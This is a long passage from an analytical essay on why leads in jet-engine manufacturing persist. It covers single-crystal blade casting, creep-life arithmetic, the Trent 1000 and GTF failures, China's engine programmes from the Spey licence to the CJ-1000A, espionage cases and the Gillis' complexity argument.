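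Skilled workers used to assemble the wax by hand. At a newer Rolls-Royce foundry in Rotherham, which cost about £110 million, a machine does in an hour what took a worker a shift. The manager told The Engineer that speed mattered less than consistency, because nobody works as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning. A colleague said the company had moved some of the skill from workers on the line to those who develop the process. Unlike ASML, which sells the machines that embody its skills, Rolls-Royce uses this one in its own foundry, so its rivals gain nothing from it.

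To cast the blade, the foundry puts the mould on a water-cooled copper plate in a vacuum furnace, heats the mould to about 1,500 °C and pours in the alloy. The furnace then lowers the mould into a cooler chamber at a few millimetres a minute, and the metal solidifies from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow on the cold plate, but to reach the blade they must pass through the "pigtail", a channel shaped like three turns of a corkscrew. The fastest-growing crystal crowds out the others and fills the mould. The blade then has no boundaries between crystals, where hot metal under load tends to slip and crack.

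Pratt & Whitney's researchers came across this trick in the 1960s while casting blades made of long parallel crystals. A right-angle bend near the bottom of the mould let fewer crystals through, two bends let through fewer still, and a smooth spiral let through only one. The company went from the idea to a production engine in ten years, with a laboratory that employed over 200 people at its peak. Langston notes in *A Singular Sensation* that comparable advances in gas turbines typically take 30 years or more. Rolls-Royce was making single-crystal blades in the 1980s, so the technique did not stay exclusive for long.

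A foundry that understands the principle still has to make it work for a particular blade. Problems usually occur at the platform, a shelf between the blade's aerofoil and its root. The platform's outer corners cool faster than the place where it joins the aerofoil, so the liquid metal in the corners can drop well below its freezing point before the main crystal arrives, and then a new crystal, called a stray grain, forms. *Novel casting processes for single-crystal turbine blades of superalloys* (Ma, 2018) shows a blade with three stray grains, cast from an alloy that can stay liquid only about 10 degrees below its freezing point. A similar blade, cast from an alloy that can stay liquid 50 degrees below its freezing point, had no stray grains, but small arms broke off the growing crystal and left misaligned fragments.

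Cooling the whole mould harder makes the corners worse. One of Ma's remedies is to embed a piece of graphite in the mould to draw heat out of the slow-cooling joint. Ma works at a research institute in Shenzhen, so both the problem and this solution are known in China. But each new blade has different corners, so its foundry has to work out where to put the graphite and how fast to lower the mould.

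Stray grains can be very damaging. Gabb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Fatigue Failures at Defective Grains in a Single Crystal Nickel-Base Superalloy*, repeatedly loaded test bars at 815 °C until they broke. Many lasted between 54,569 and 273,873 cycles. Another group broke after 934 to 26,883 cycles, and examination under a microscope showed that nearly all of these bars had failed at a stray grain. The smallest of these grains was a tenth of a millimetre wide. The researchers, most of them at NASA, had not expected to find stray grains, since the bars came from a standard industrial process. The bars were also simple and solid, so they should be easier to cast than a hollow blade.

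A good casting can still develop defects during heat treatment, a cycle of about 22 hours that gives the gamma-prime islands their final size. If shrinkage or rough handling has deformed the metal by as little as 1 per cent, new crystals can grow when it is heated. Foundries can sometimes use scientific measurements instead of trial and error at this stage. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Nickel based superalloys* reports that Rolls-Royce used a neutron beam to follow changes inside the alloy during heating, confirmed the cause of a surface defect and changed its process to prevent it.

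Machines then drill the cooling holes with electric sparks. Air flows out of the holes and forms a cooler film over the blade, and each hole has its own size, angle and shape. A rival can buy a used blade and measure every hole, but it won't learn which patterns the maker tried and rejected. The maker then applies a metal bond coat and a layer of zirconia ceramic, both well-documented materials, to insulate the blade from the gas.

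The Derby foundry makes 300,000 blades a year and inspects every one, using X-rays and a dye that seeps into cracks. It has to keep records for each blade's whole life, about ten years, and it keeps them on paper in case today's computer systems disappear.

### How many castings pass

Good figures for casting yield are scarce. Langston puts the yield of single-crystal blades for aircraft engines at over 95 per cent. Metallurgists who studied defective blades put the overall yield of a typical foundry at 67 per cent, with stray grains and similar flaws a major cause of rejection. Aakash, in *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*, estimates 50 to 70 per cent for established makers and "the low tens for years" for a newcomer, but cites no source. These estimates may be compatible, because yield can be measured for the casting step alone or for the whole process from wax to final inspection,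 and mature parts have higher yields than new ones. Langston does not define his figure, so one can safely say only that experienced foundries get somewhere between two-thirds and 95 per cent.

Even a yield of 67 per cent is tolerable, because each good blade costs only about 40 per cent more than at a foundry with a yield of 95 per cent. A mediocre process raises the cost of large AI chips far more. A newcomer with a yield of 15 per cent would pay about six times as much per good blade as the best foundries. No airline supplier could stay in business at that cost, but a government might accept it for fighter engines.

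Angel and Basak write that a set of 40 single-crystal blades costs over $600,000 and takes 60 to 90 weeks to produce, partly because the foundry has to go through several prototypes. In that time, a chipmaker could run a wafer through its whole process at least four times.

The equipment is easier to get than in chipmaking. Aakash names four companies in Germany, France and the United States that build the casting furnaces, so there is no equivalent of ASML. He argues that the real secrets are the trace elements that prevent failures after long use and the experience a foundry needs to know what to change when yield drops. His point about experience is convincing, but the one about trace elements is weaker, since published tables include many of them and a laboratory can find others by analysing a blade.

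### Why twenty degrees matter

A blade that passes every inspection may still wear out too soon. Under constant load, hot metal slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. They estimate how long a part will last with the Larson–Miller relation, in which T is the temperature of the metal in kelvins and t is its life in hours under a given load:

T(20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

The 20 is an empirical value that works reasonably well for many alloys. Suppose a blade lasts 20,000 hours at 1,300 K. The constant is then 1,300 × 24.30, or about 31,590, and the lives at other temperatures follow from it:

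| Metal temperature | Creep life |
|---|---|
| 1,280 K | About 48,000 hours |
| 1,300 K | 20,000 hours |
| 1,320 K | About 8,600 hours |
| 1,340 K | About 3,800 hours |
| 1,400 K | About 370 hours |

Running 20 degrees, or 1.5 per cent, too hot shortens the blade's life by more than half. A partly blocked cooling hole or a thin patch in the ceramic coating could cause that error. A follower can therefore copy a blade closely enough to match the original engine's thrust on a test stand and still have an engine that needs an overhaul twice as often.

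The relation also lets engineers speed up their tests. In this example, 15 days at 1,400 K use up as much creep life as 20,000 hours at 1,300 K. The shortcut works only if the metal fails in the same way at both temperatures. Engineers can't use it to predict cracks caused by thousands of take-offs, or corrosion from polluted air.

### What a test programme can show

To certify a new type of engine, the maker runs engines on the ground and on test aircraft, and shows that they can withstand ice, dust, birds and the loss of a fan blade. American and European rules include a 150-hour endurance test, but makers do far more testing than that. General Electric ran the GE9X, the engine for Boeing's 777X, for 5,000 hours and 8,000 simulated flights, according to Aakash, who adds that an entirely new design would need considerably more.

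Such a programme finds gross faults but cannot establish how reliable the engine is. A twin-engine airliner can fly for hours over the ocean only if its engines almost never shut down. American guidelines for flights up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport use a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000. If shutdowns happen at random at an average rate λ (lambda) per hour, the chance of seeing none in H hours follows the same formula as a chip's chance of escaping random flaws:

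P(no shutdowns) = exp(−λH)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a maker needs about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown. An engine with exactly that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of running that long without one (exp(−0.00002 × H) = 0.05 gives H = 3.0/0.00002). A single shutdown raises the requirement to about 237,000 hours. The GE9X's 5,000 hours, even without any shutdowns, would rule out only rates above 0.6 per 1,000 hours, thirty times the guideline. Established makers can support their case with experience from similar engines, which a newcomer doesn't have.

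Ten test engines running day and night would need 20 months to reach 150,000 engine-hours. Airlines flying 50 twin-engine aircraft 12 hours a day would add 1,200 engine-hours daily and reach that total in about four months.

But the formula assumes that an old engine is no more likely to fail than a new one. A hundred and fifty engines that have each run for 1,000 hours also total 150,000 hours, but they provide no evidence about what happens to a blade after 10,000. A maker can accumulate hours faster by running more engines, but it cannot make any one engine age faster without changing the conditions. The oldest engine in a fleet, running 12 hours a day, takes more than four and a half years to reach 20,000 hours. By then the maker may have delivered hundreds of engines with the same hidden fault.

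### How the data get back to the maker

Airlines own or lease their engines, but the makers have arranged to keep learning from them. Under Rolls-Royce's TotalCare contracts, an airline pays a fixed price per hour flown, and Rolls-Royce handles maintenance and pays if parts wear out early. The company analyses 5 million engine readings a day, according to Rolls-Royce's *The Trent 1000 XE*. Its workshops also receive the worn parts, so engineers can compare a blade's condition with the flights it has made and with the foundry's records.

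The contracts make durability profitable for the maker. Aakash writes that manufacturers usually sell new engines at about cost and earn most of their profit from servicing and parts. A new competitor has to survive years of low profits before its engines need overhauls, and it has no workshop data for predicting what those overhauls will cost.

Fleet data are secrets rather than tacit know-how, so a thief could copy them. But they would be less useful than they look, because they describe another maker's engine, with its own temperatures, vibrations and cooling. The judgement of engineers who have examined thousands of worn blades is harder to steal. Makers with few engines in long service get little practice at examining worn parts, and Chinese engines last at best a quarter as long as Western ones, according to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues.

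### Rolls-Royce and the Trent 1000

Despite decades of data and experience, Rolls-Royce had trouble with the Trent 1000, one of the two engines available for Boeing's 787. Rolls-Royce acknowledges in *Trent 1000 durability* that parts in three areas of the engine wore out early. Polluted air around certain airports corroded the intermediate turbine's blades. Under some conditions, the wake from the fan made compressor blades resonate until they cracked. Some cooling holes in the high-pressure turbine were poorly designed.

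At the peak in 2018, airlines had about 50 aircraft grounded, according to Australian Aviation's *Rolls-Royce making good progress on Trent 1000 engine issues*. American regulators also restricted how far some 787s could fly from an airport. The Trent 1000 had passed its certification tests, but those tests could hardly have reproduced years of flights through one city's air pollution.

Rolls-Royce expected problems with the high-pressure blades in a later version, the Trent 1000 TEN, and told airlines that the blades would last only 1,000 flights. It then examined blades from a small group of engines that flew often and near the upper end of their operating range. Only from these blades, already in use, did it learn that a third of the fleet would need new ones even sooner, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 TEN high-pressure turbine blade life-cycle update*.

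Rolls-Royce's Simon Burr told investors that the alloy had been in use for over a decade and was known to work, according to a transcript of the call, *Trading & Trent 1000 Update*. Another Rolls-Royce engine, the Trent XWB, also used it. But using it in a slightly different blade, with different holes, was enough to cause years of trouble.

In November 2019 Rolls-Royce put the total cost at about £2.4 billion between 2017 and 2023, up from an earlier estimate of £1.6 billion, and postponed the improved blade to 2021 (*Trading and Trent 1000 update*, 2019). By mid-2020 Trent 1000 problems were no longer grounding any aircraft, though FlightGlobal notes that the pandemic helped by reducing flying. The improved blade was not certified for the Trent 1000 until June 2025, when Rolls-Royce (2025) announced that more improvements would follow from early 2026.

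Rolls-Royce says the new blade gets 40 per cent more cooling air, runs 45 °C cooler and lets the engine stay on the wing three times as long. By the Larson–Miller relation, a 45-degree drop from 1,300 K would lengthen creep life about sevenfold. Evidently other things besides creep limit the engine's time on the wing, which is another reason a formula cannot replace service experience.

### Pratt & Whitney's contaminated discs

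The worst recent failure began with the metal powder used to make turbine discs, the heavy discs that hold the turbine blades at their rims. Makers use powder for the most highly stressed discs because it gives a more uniform alloy than a large casting would. They spray molten alloy into fine droplets, which freeze into powder, then press and forge the powder into shape. A foreign particle in the powder can start a crack that grows with every flight, and if the disc bursts, the engine's casing cannot hold the fragments.

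This happened in March 2020 to a V2500, an older engine used on Airbus's A320 family. Investigators eventually traced the failure to microscopic iron particles in powder from one of Pratt & Whitney's own plants, AirInsight reports. The problem also affected the company's newest airliner engine, the geared turbofan (GTF), which powers many of the newer A320neo aircraft. The suspect GTF discs were made between the end of 2015 and the third quarter of 2021, according to AirInsight's *RTX expects GTF groundings to peak this quarter*. Pratt & Whitney had therefore been making them for more than four years before the V2500 failed, and continued for over a year afterwards.

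In 2023 the parent company, RTX, told airlines that 600 to 700 engines would need workshop visits, on top of the 1,200 it had already announced. A workshop has to remove the engine and take it apart to inspect a disc with ultrasound. RTX expected each engine to be away for about 300 days and as many as 650 aircraft to be grounded at once. Groundings peaked slightly below that number in the second quarter of 2024, according to Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney GTF Inspection Plan Metrics Remain Steady*. RTX estimated the gross cost to itself and its partners at $6 billion to $7 billion.

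The inspections continued in 2026. Aviation Today reports that Pratt & Whitney widened them after finding more suspect parts. Early in the year hundreds of aircraft were still waiting, and the company had to choose between Airbus, which wanted new engines, and 72 airlines and other operators that wanted spares (The Air Current, 2026). Airways' *Five Takeaways from Pratt's Farnborough Comeback Bid* reports that Pratt & Whitney's commercial chief, Rick Deurloo, later said groundings were "coming down dramatically" but refused to give a number. By then the GTF had flown 55 million hours.

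Pratt & Whitney had used powder metal for decades and had invented the single-crystal blade. It clearly knew how to make clean discs, but it did not apply that knowledge consistently in one plant, and its inspections missed the resulting defects. Rolls-Royce's mistakes were mostly in design, and it made them while trying to build a more efficient engine. Leaders can lose ground either way, as Intel did at 10 nm.

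No newcomer took advantage of these faults. Airlines unhappy with the Trent 1000 could order their next 787s with General Electric's engine, and those unhappy with the GTF could choose the LEAP, which General Electric makes with the French company Safran. Those were the only certified alternatives for these aircraft. Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney also had the cash to compensate airlines and the workshops to repair the engines. A new manufacturer with a fault on this scale would probably have gone bankrupt without government money.

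## China's engine programmes from the Spey licence to the CJ-1000A

China's engine makers have long had government backing, so a fault like Pratt & Whitney's would not have bankrupted them. They have tried almost every way of acquiring know-how, including a licence, foreign trainers, subcontracting, copying imported engines, hiring experts and theft. By December 2026 China had fighter engines of its own, but no airline was flying a Chinese turbofan.

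China's jet engine industry began in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union supplied blueprints and manufacturing equipment for early jet engines and trained Chinese engineers. The training stopped in 1960, when the two governments fell out. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) argues that losing this training did lasting harm. Chinese factories had the Soviet designs but too few experienced people to do more than modest upgrades.

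### The Spey licence

In 1975 Rolls-Royce licensed China to build the Spey Mk 202, the turbofan in Britain's Phantom fighters. The engine dated from the 1960s but was a generation ahead of anything China could make. The buyer, the Xian Aero-Engine Company, also acquired modern lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short training courses.

The plan was to build only ten engines, four from parts made in Xian and the rest from British kits. Xian's managers believed they could learn to copy the Spey by taking a few apart and studying them. Rolls-Royce's advisers were baffled, and said that a company masters an engine by producing it in series. They could do little to help with the ten engines because the Chinese side kept them out of the factory, and engineers came to their hotels to ask questions instead.

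The laser builders in Collins's study learned from visits because they could see things they would not have thought to ask about. In Xian, the experts who might have spotted a mistake on the factory floor heard only about problems the local engineers had already noticed.

The Spey also lacked a customer. In the early 1980s The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (5)* called the Xian engines "expensive failures". The Chinese air force refused to buy them because they were too small for bombers and too large for fighters. China had apparently bought the licence before designing an aircraft for the engine, and officials were trying to persuade the navy to use it in patrol boats. Without orders, Xian would have had little chance to practise even if its managers had understood the need. In 1980 Xian proposed developing a new version with Rolls-Royce, which declined because it saw no market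 for an upgrade of an obsolete engine.

The two companies started again in 1996 with a joint factory that made low-pressure turbine blades for airliners, along with guide vanes, which steer the gas onto the blades. Rolls-Royce also bought Chinese-made metal rings for several of its engines, in a contract that Flight International valued at $10 million. Subcontracting gave Chinese workers practice making the same part repeatedly for a demanding customer, but it did not teach them to make the hottest blades, because low-pressure blades sit further back, where the gas has cooled.

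In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys for the JH-7, a naval strike aircraft, and reportedly agreed again to local production. China finally had an aircraft that needed the engine, and in 2003 it certified its own version, the WS-9 Qinling.

### When the WS-9 reached production

The sources disagree about when regular production began, partly because they describe different stages.

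| Source | Date | Stage | Years after the 1975 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | 2003 | Certification | 28 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Late 2000s | Serial production | 32 to 34 |
| Chinese military newspaper | By July 2010 | Small batches | At most 35 |
| Holderness and colleagues | 2013 | Production of home-made engines | 38 |
| Aakash | 2013 | Large-scale production | 38 |

The 2010 newspaper interview with Ye Xinnong, the navy's chief representative at the engine plant, is the closest to a first-hand source. China Defense Blog reproduces it in *JH-7A's WS-9 Qinling engine* (2010). Ye described a first engine with some Chinese parts, then one made entirely in China, then approval for small-batch production. The blog concludes that the engine was fully Chinese by the spring of 2009, but Ye gave that date for the first repair of a WS-9 away from the factory.

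The dates are compatible if production began in small batches in the late 2000s and had grown by 2013. On that reading, Xian took over 30 years to go from a licence to regular production, when China had expected about ten. That put the WS-9 some 40 years behind the original Spey, which was in British service by the late 1960s.

This is strong evidence that drawings, machines and a few months' training are not enough. It is weaker evidence of how long it takes to acquire the know-how, because Xian had no orders and little money for much of that time. It progressed quickly once it had an aircraft to supply and was working more closely with Rolls-Royce.

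Ye's interview also shows that the makers learned from engines in service. Salty sea air was corroding the navy's engines and shortening their lives, so engineers protected the parts with coatings. They also built a cart for washing deposits out of the compressor.

### Russian engines and the WS-10

After the Soviet Union collapsed, China could buy from Russia what the West would no longer sell it. It also changed its approach, buying finished engines for immediate use while negotiating for the technology. Russia licensed production of its Su-27 fighter and supplied whole assembly lines, and Russian engineers worked as consultants in the Chinese factories. China also recruited hundreds of Russian defence scientists and engineers, most of them in the 1990s.

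Russia agreed to build a workshop where the Chinese could maintain and repair the AL-31, the Su-27's engine. They probably learned things from the worn parts that they could not have learned from a new engine.

The WS-10, which China had been developing since about 1990, was meant to replace the AL-31. Holderness and colleagues say it was based on technology that Chinese engineers copied from the Su-27 without permission. In 2019, an official at the Russian state company Rostec was still complaining publicly about Chinese copies of Russian engines and aircraft.

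For years the WS-10 was not good enough to replace imported AL-31s. China received four AL-31s in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. Some of the increase must reflect a growing air force, but a country with a dependable engine of its own would hardly have bought so many from a supplier it distrusted. StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020) attributes the poor record of Chinese engines generally to problems with durable materials, efficient design and quality control. It reports that by 2019, about 30 years after work on the WS-10 began, all new Chinese fighters had some version of it.

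Even then, China relied heavily on two Russian engines, the AL-31 and the D-30KP, according to *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (Narayanan, 2024). The two accounts are consistent, because older fighters keep their Russian engines for years and the D-30KP powers bombers and transport aircraft, for which the WS-10 is unsuitable.

Official Chinese figures need similar care. In 2016 Wu Guohui, a military pilot and professor, told the newspaper 京华时报 that about 90 per cent of the engines in China's main combat aircraft were domestic. He counted engines that China had imported, copied and then improved as domestic. He thought China would have had no engine industry without copying, which had also trained its designers and production workers. That is a fair point in favour of copying, although the Spey shows how slow it can be.

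### The WS-15

China's main stealth fighter, the J-20, was ready long before the engine its designers wanted for it. It entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. Li (2026) reports in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* that a version with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021. Those engines were still not the one the designers wanted, the WS-15, which had been in development since the 1990s.

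The WS-15 is supposed to let the J-20 cruise faster than sound without afterburners, which add thrust by injecting fuel into the exhaust but burn it very quickly. A Chinese engine expert said the WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022, and a prototype reportedly flew with two of the engines in 2023. Aakash writes that the WS-15 entered production that same year.

However, nobody outside China knows how many are in service. The upgraded J-20A appeared at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. In *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, Newdick (2026) identified its engines as WS-10s from their nozzle shape. He suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10s powerful enough. The aircraft at Zhuhai are evidence against a complete switch to the WS-15.

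A few days later China's state engine company exhibited Tianshan, a powerful new fighter engine with single-crystal turbine blades. *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards* (Liang, 2026) cites a state television report that the engine was already flying in advanced fighters. Tianshan could be the WS-15 under a new name, but that is a guess. A company's exhibit and a state broadcaster's report are poor evidence of how long the engine lasts.

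### Money and the 2016 merger

China spent little on engines in the twentieth century relative to its ambitions. It put its best resources into nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, and military budgets shrank in the 1980s. According to Cheung and colleagues, development of the WP-6, the main fighter engine from the 1960s to the 1980s, received 150 million yuan over 20 years, about 5 per cent of the cost of a comparable Western programme. Lack of money must therefore explain part of the early lag.

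Serious funding came later, in 2013, when the government announced a $16 billion programme to fix its engine problems. Aakash puts total investment since 1986 at hundreds of billions but names no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier years of little funding.

In August 2016 the government moved the engine business out of AVIC, the state aircraft group, and into a new company, the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC). AECC started with about 96,000 employees and 50 billion yuan of registered capital. Engine makers no longer had to compete with aircraft projects for money and attention within one group. But the reorganisation could not make up for a shortage of experienced people. According to an article that Cheung and colleagues cite, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five aero-engine experts in 2010, and most of them had retired.

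The merger's effects are hard to isolate. Three years after it, all new fighters had Chinese engines, but most of the work on the WS-10 had been done before AECC was formed. In 2017 Chinese analysts still judged that the country had "no mature products for aviation engines".

The new money could at least buy equipment, and China imported its most complex machine tools, which cut metal along five or more axes at once, from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy. Holderness and colleagues point out that an engine with only Chinese parts may still depend on these tools. Unlike ASML's lithography machines, they come from several countries, and China has been able to keep buying them.

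### What spies could and could not supply

In *Buy, Build, or Steal*, Saunders and Wiseman (2011) predicted that China would turn increasingly to espionage for military aviation technology it could neither buy nor develop. American prosecutors have since brought several cases involving engines, including civil aircraft engines.

The best-known prosecution is that of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security in Jiangsu province. Prosecutors said he was trying to obtain General Electric's method of making fan blades, and the casing around the fan, from composites of carbon fibre and resin. Composite parts save weight, but the blades have to survive a collision with a bird, and the casing has to contain any blade that breaks off.

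In 2017 a General Electric engineer accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. Xu met him there under a false name and paid him for the talk. Early in 2018 Xu asked him for design information and then for a list of the files on his work computer. By then the company was working with the FBI, which controlled what the engineer sent. Belgian police arrested Xu that April, when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later.

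The jury found Xu guilty of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets, so the verdict does not establish that China obtained the composite process. But his methods suggest he knew documents might not be enough. Holderness and colleagues note that he also wanted Western experts to talk to Chinese engineers and help them improve their manufacturing. A stolen file could give the shape of a blade and the order of its carbon-fibre layers, but an experienced engineer could also explain why the layers of a particular blade had separated as it hardened.

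An October 2018 indictment alleges a broader operation in which other Jiangsu intelligence officers and their hackers tried, between 2010 and 2015, to steal the technology of an airliner turbofan that a French and an American company were developing together. A Chinese state company was working on a comparable engine at the time. In a separate case in 2022, a jury in New York State convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, of conspiring to steal turbine-sealing technology. Holderness and colleagues misdate the conviction to 2018, the year of his arrest.

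In 1985 the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology shortened Soviet weapons projects by up to two years if they were well advanced, and by up to five if they were at an early stage. Cheung and colleagues cite the assessment, which drew on classified Soviet documents. Saving five years would be valuable for Chinese engine programmes but would still leave most of a 30-year lag.

Holderness and colleagues conclude that China has not managed to build a self-sufficient engine industry with what it stole. They quote David Markov, a defence analyst, as saying that many Chinese engineers "lack the know-how that comes from apprenticeship programs and decades of specialized experience". That is probably right about the industry as a whole. But a theft that saved engineers a year of failed experiments would leave no trace in the finished engine, so outsiders may be underestimating what China has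 gained.

### The CJ-1000A

The C919, China's first large modern airliner, has carried passengers since May 2023. It uses the LEAP-1C engine from CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and Safran. AECC is developing the CJ-1000A as an alternative.

Work on the CJ-1000A began in 2009. Its developers hoped to start production by 2015, but they did not complete the first prototypes until 2017, and flight tests on a four-engine freighter began in 2023. CFM launched the LEAP in 2008, only a year before work on the CJ-1000A began, and airlines were flying it by 2016. CFM had decades of experience with the LEAP's predecessor, the CFM56, and the workshop data that came with it.

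By late November 2026 the CJ-1000A had completed most of its certification tests. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that China's civil aviation authority is reviewing the engine and could approve it in 2027 or 2028. AECC ran many of the tests on ground stands or in chambers that simulate altitude, so they add little to the engine's flight hours.

Even after the engine is approved, AECC would have to satisfy inspectors that it can build every engine to the same standard before it could enter service. The C919's makers would also have to install the engine, make test flights and get the aircraft approved again, because a new engine changes the loads on the structure and the airflow over the wing, and has to work with the existing flight controls. The Star's *China’s jet engine powers towards certification and test flights, sources say* (2026) describes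 the coming certification as one step in a long journey to commercial use. Aakash expects the engine on the C919 no earlier than 2030 and sees no prospect of American or European approval, which would confine it mostly to China.

In 2025, the United States gave China another reason to persist. During a trade dispute that year, the Trump administration suspended exports of aircraft engines and related technology to China, including the LEAP-1C. It restored the licences within weeks, but Chinese officials had seen that Washington could halt C919 production. If Washington suspended exports again in 2027, China would probably have no replacement engine in service for at least three years.

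Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' base in Zhuhai, told the South China Morning Post that the aim was to secure supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace every imported engine. A country that wants to protect itself against an embargo can accept an engine that burns more fuel or needs more repairs. The CJ-1000A could therefore be a success for the Chinese government even if no airline would choose it freely.

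### Thrust is easier to match than life or fuel burn

Published comparisons usually start with thrust, which a maker can measure on a test stand in an afternoon. The table below gives thrust in tonnes and dates each engine by regular production or first service.

| Chinese engine and date | Western equivalent and date | Lag | Thrust | Service life | Fuel burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-9, late 2000s | Rolls-Royce Spey, late 1960s | About 40 years | Same basic design | No public figures | No public figures |
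| WS-10, about 2010; in all new fighters by 2019 | General Electric F110, 1986 | 24 to 33 years | 14.5–15.9 in the best versions; F110 began at 12.7 | At best a quarter of Western engines', by a general estimate | No public figures |
| WS-15, 2023 at the earliest | Pratt & Whitney F119, 2001 | At least 22 years | 16.3 reported, 18.1 intended; F119 15.9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| CJ-1000A, 2030 at the earliest | CFM LEAP, 2016 | At least 14 years | 13.5 intended; LEAP-1C about 14 | Unknown | Target 7% below LEAP-1C |

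The lags seem to be shrinking, but the two shortest are minimums. The last one also holds only if the CJ-1000A equals the LEAP, and the CJ-1000A's fuel target looks very ambitious for a company's first airliner engine. CFM says the LEAP burns about 15 per cent less fuel than the CFM56. If the CJ-1000A were only as efficient as the CFM56 versions of the late 1990s, its real lag would be more than 30 years.

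A fighter engine can match a rival's maximum thrust and still perform worse in other ways. On paper, the strongest WS-10 produces as much thrust as the American F119 with the afterburner on. China is still developing the WS-15 because that thrust doesn't let a fighter cruise faster than sound with the afterburner off. Aakash reports a Chinese claim that the WS-15 will let the J-20 cruise at 1.3 times the speed of sound without the afterburner, compared with 1.8 for the American F-22, but adds that China has not demonstrated this.

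Makers can also get more thrust by running an engine hotter, which shortens its life. A blade's creep life would fall from 20,000 hours at 1,300 K to 5,000 hours at about 1,333 K, according to the Larson–Miller relation. That 33-degree rise cuts the life to a quarter, the same ratio as in the general estimate for Chinese engines. This doesn't prove that Chinese engines run too hot, since weaker alloys, worse cooling or poor castings could have the same effect.

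An air force can tolerate short engine life more easily than an airline can. If a fighter flies 6,000 hours over its career and each engine lasts 1,500, the air force needs four sets of engines instead of one. That is expensive, but it keeps the factory busy. An airline would have to pay for the overhauls and lose revenue while its aircraft sat on the ground.

Reliable figures on the CJ-1000A's wear and fuel burn will have to come from airlines. If it enters service in 2030, even the oldest engines will probably not reach 20,000 hours until late 2034 or 2035.

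## Why these leads lasted when others did not

While SMIC and China's engine makers trailed their rivals, other Chinese companies overtook the foreign leaders in solar panels, electric-car batteries and high-speed trains. The same government backed them all. Any explanation of why the leads in chips and engines lasted also has to explain why the leads in these other industries did not.

### The argument from complexity

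The best-known explanation comes from the military-technology scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, dispute a common assumption in international relations, that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because the leader has already paid for the research. Their argument has four steps:

1. Weapons have become far more complex since the late nineteenth century.
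2. A country therefore needs a more advanced and more specialised industry before it can use a foreign design.
3. The know-how has become tacit, and large organisations hold it, so a rival can't easily steal or hire it.
4. Imitation therefore saves little time or money.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other. There are about 45,000 possible pairs among 300 parts, and 45 billion among 300,000. Engineers keep most of those pairs apart by dividing the aircraft into sections, but they can't foresee every clash. Mauro Gilli gave the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady the example of a perfect component that corrodes early because of the metal next to it. Software adds more risks. The F-35 fighter runs 5.6 million lines of code, which would contain about 33,000 defects at 5.9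 per 1,000 lines, a rate the Gillis call relatively small in War on the Rocks.

On the second step, the Gillis point out that the same machine tools once made sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. By the Cold War, moving between industries like this was much harder. The Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them. The Gillis' account ends there, but in the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine broke Western export rules by selling the Soviet Union suitable machines with Norwegian controllers, so at least part of what Soviet engineers had lacked was equipment they could buy.

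The third step has better support. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could bring only a fraction of the know-how. Even the organisation that developed the know-how can lose it. The United States made Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost all the experts had left by the time it needed more. Making it again took ten years and over $90 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the process depended on an impurity in the original raw material, which modern purification removed. The original makers, like some of the laser builders with their short wires, hadn't known why their method worked.

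### Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their conclusion on two cases. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and its steam turbines and big guns of a single calibre made older battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience with advanced warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines and resisted more expensive ships. By the Gillis' count, Germany still caught up within three to five years, partly because it could draw on civilian industry. Six inches of Krupp's armour plate worked about as well as 8 inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

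The estimate slightly understates Germany's lag. Germany's first all-big-gun battleship, the Nassau, entered service in 1909 with old-fashioned piston engines, and its first turbine-driven battleship followed in 1912. But even a six-year lag is short compared with the second case.

The United States put the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005. China had begun developing its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s, with plenty of foreign help. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth-fighter designs, and China acquired an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. China's J-20 still didn't enter service until 2017, 12 years after the F-22. The Gillis judged it inferior because its engines were weak, its flight-control software was troublesome, and radar could detect it too easily from the side and rear.

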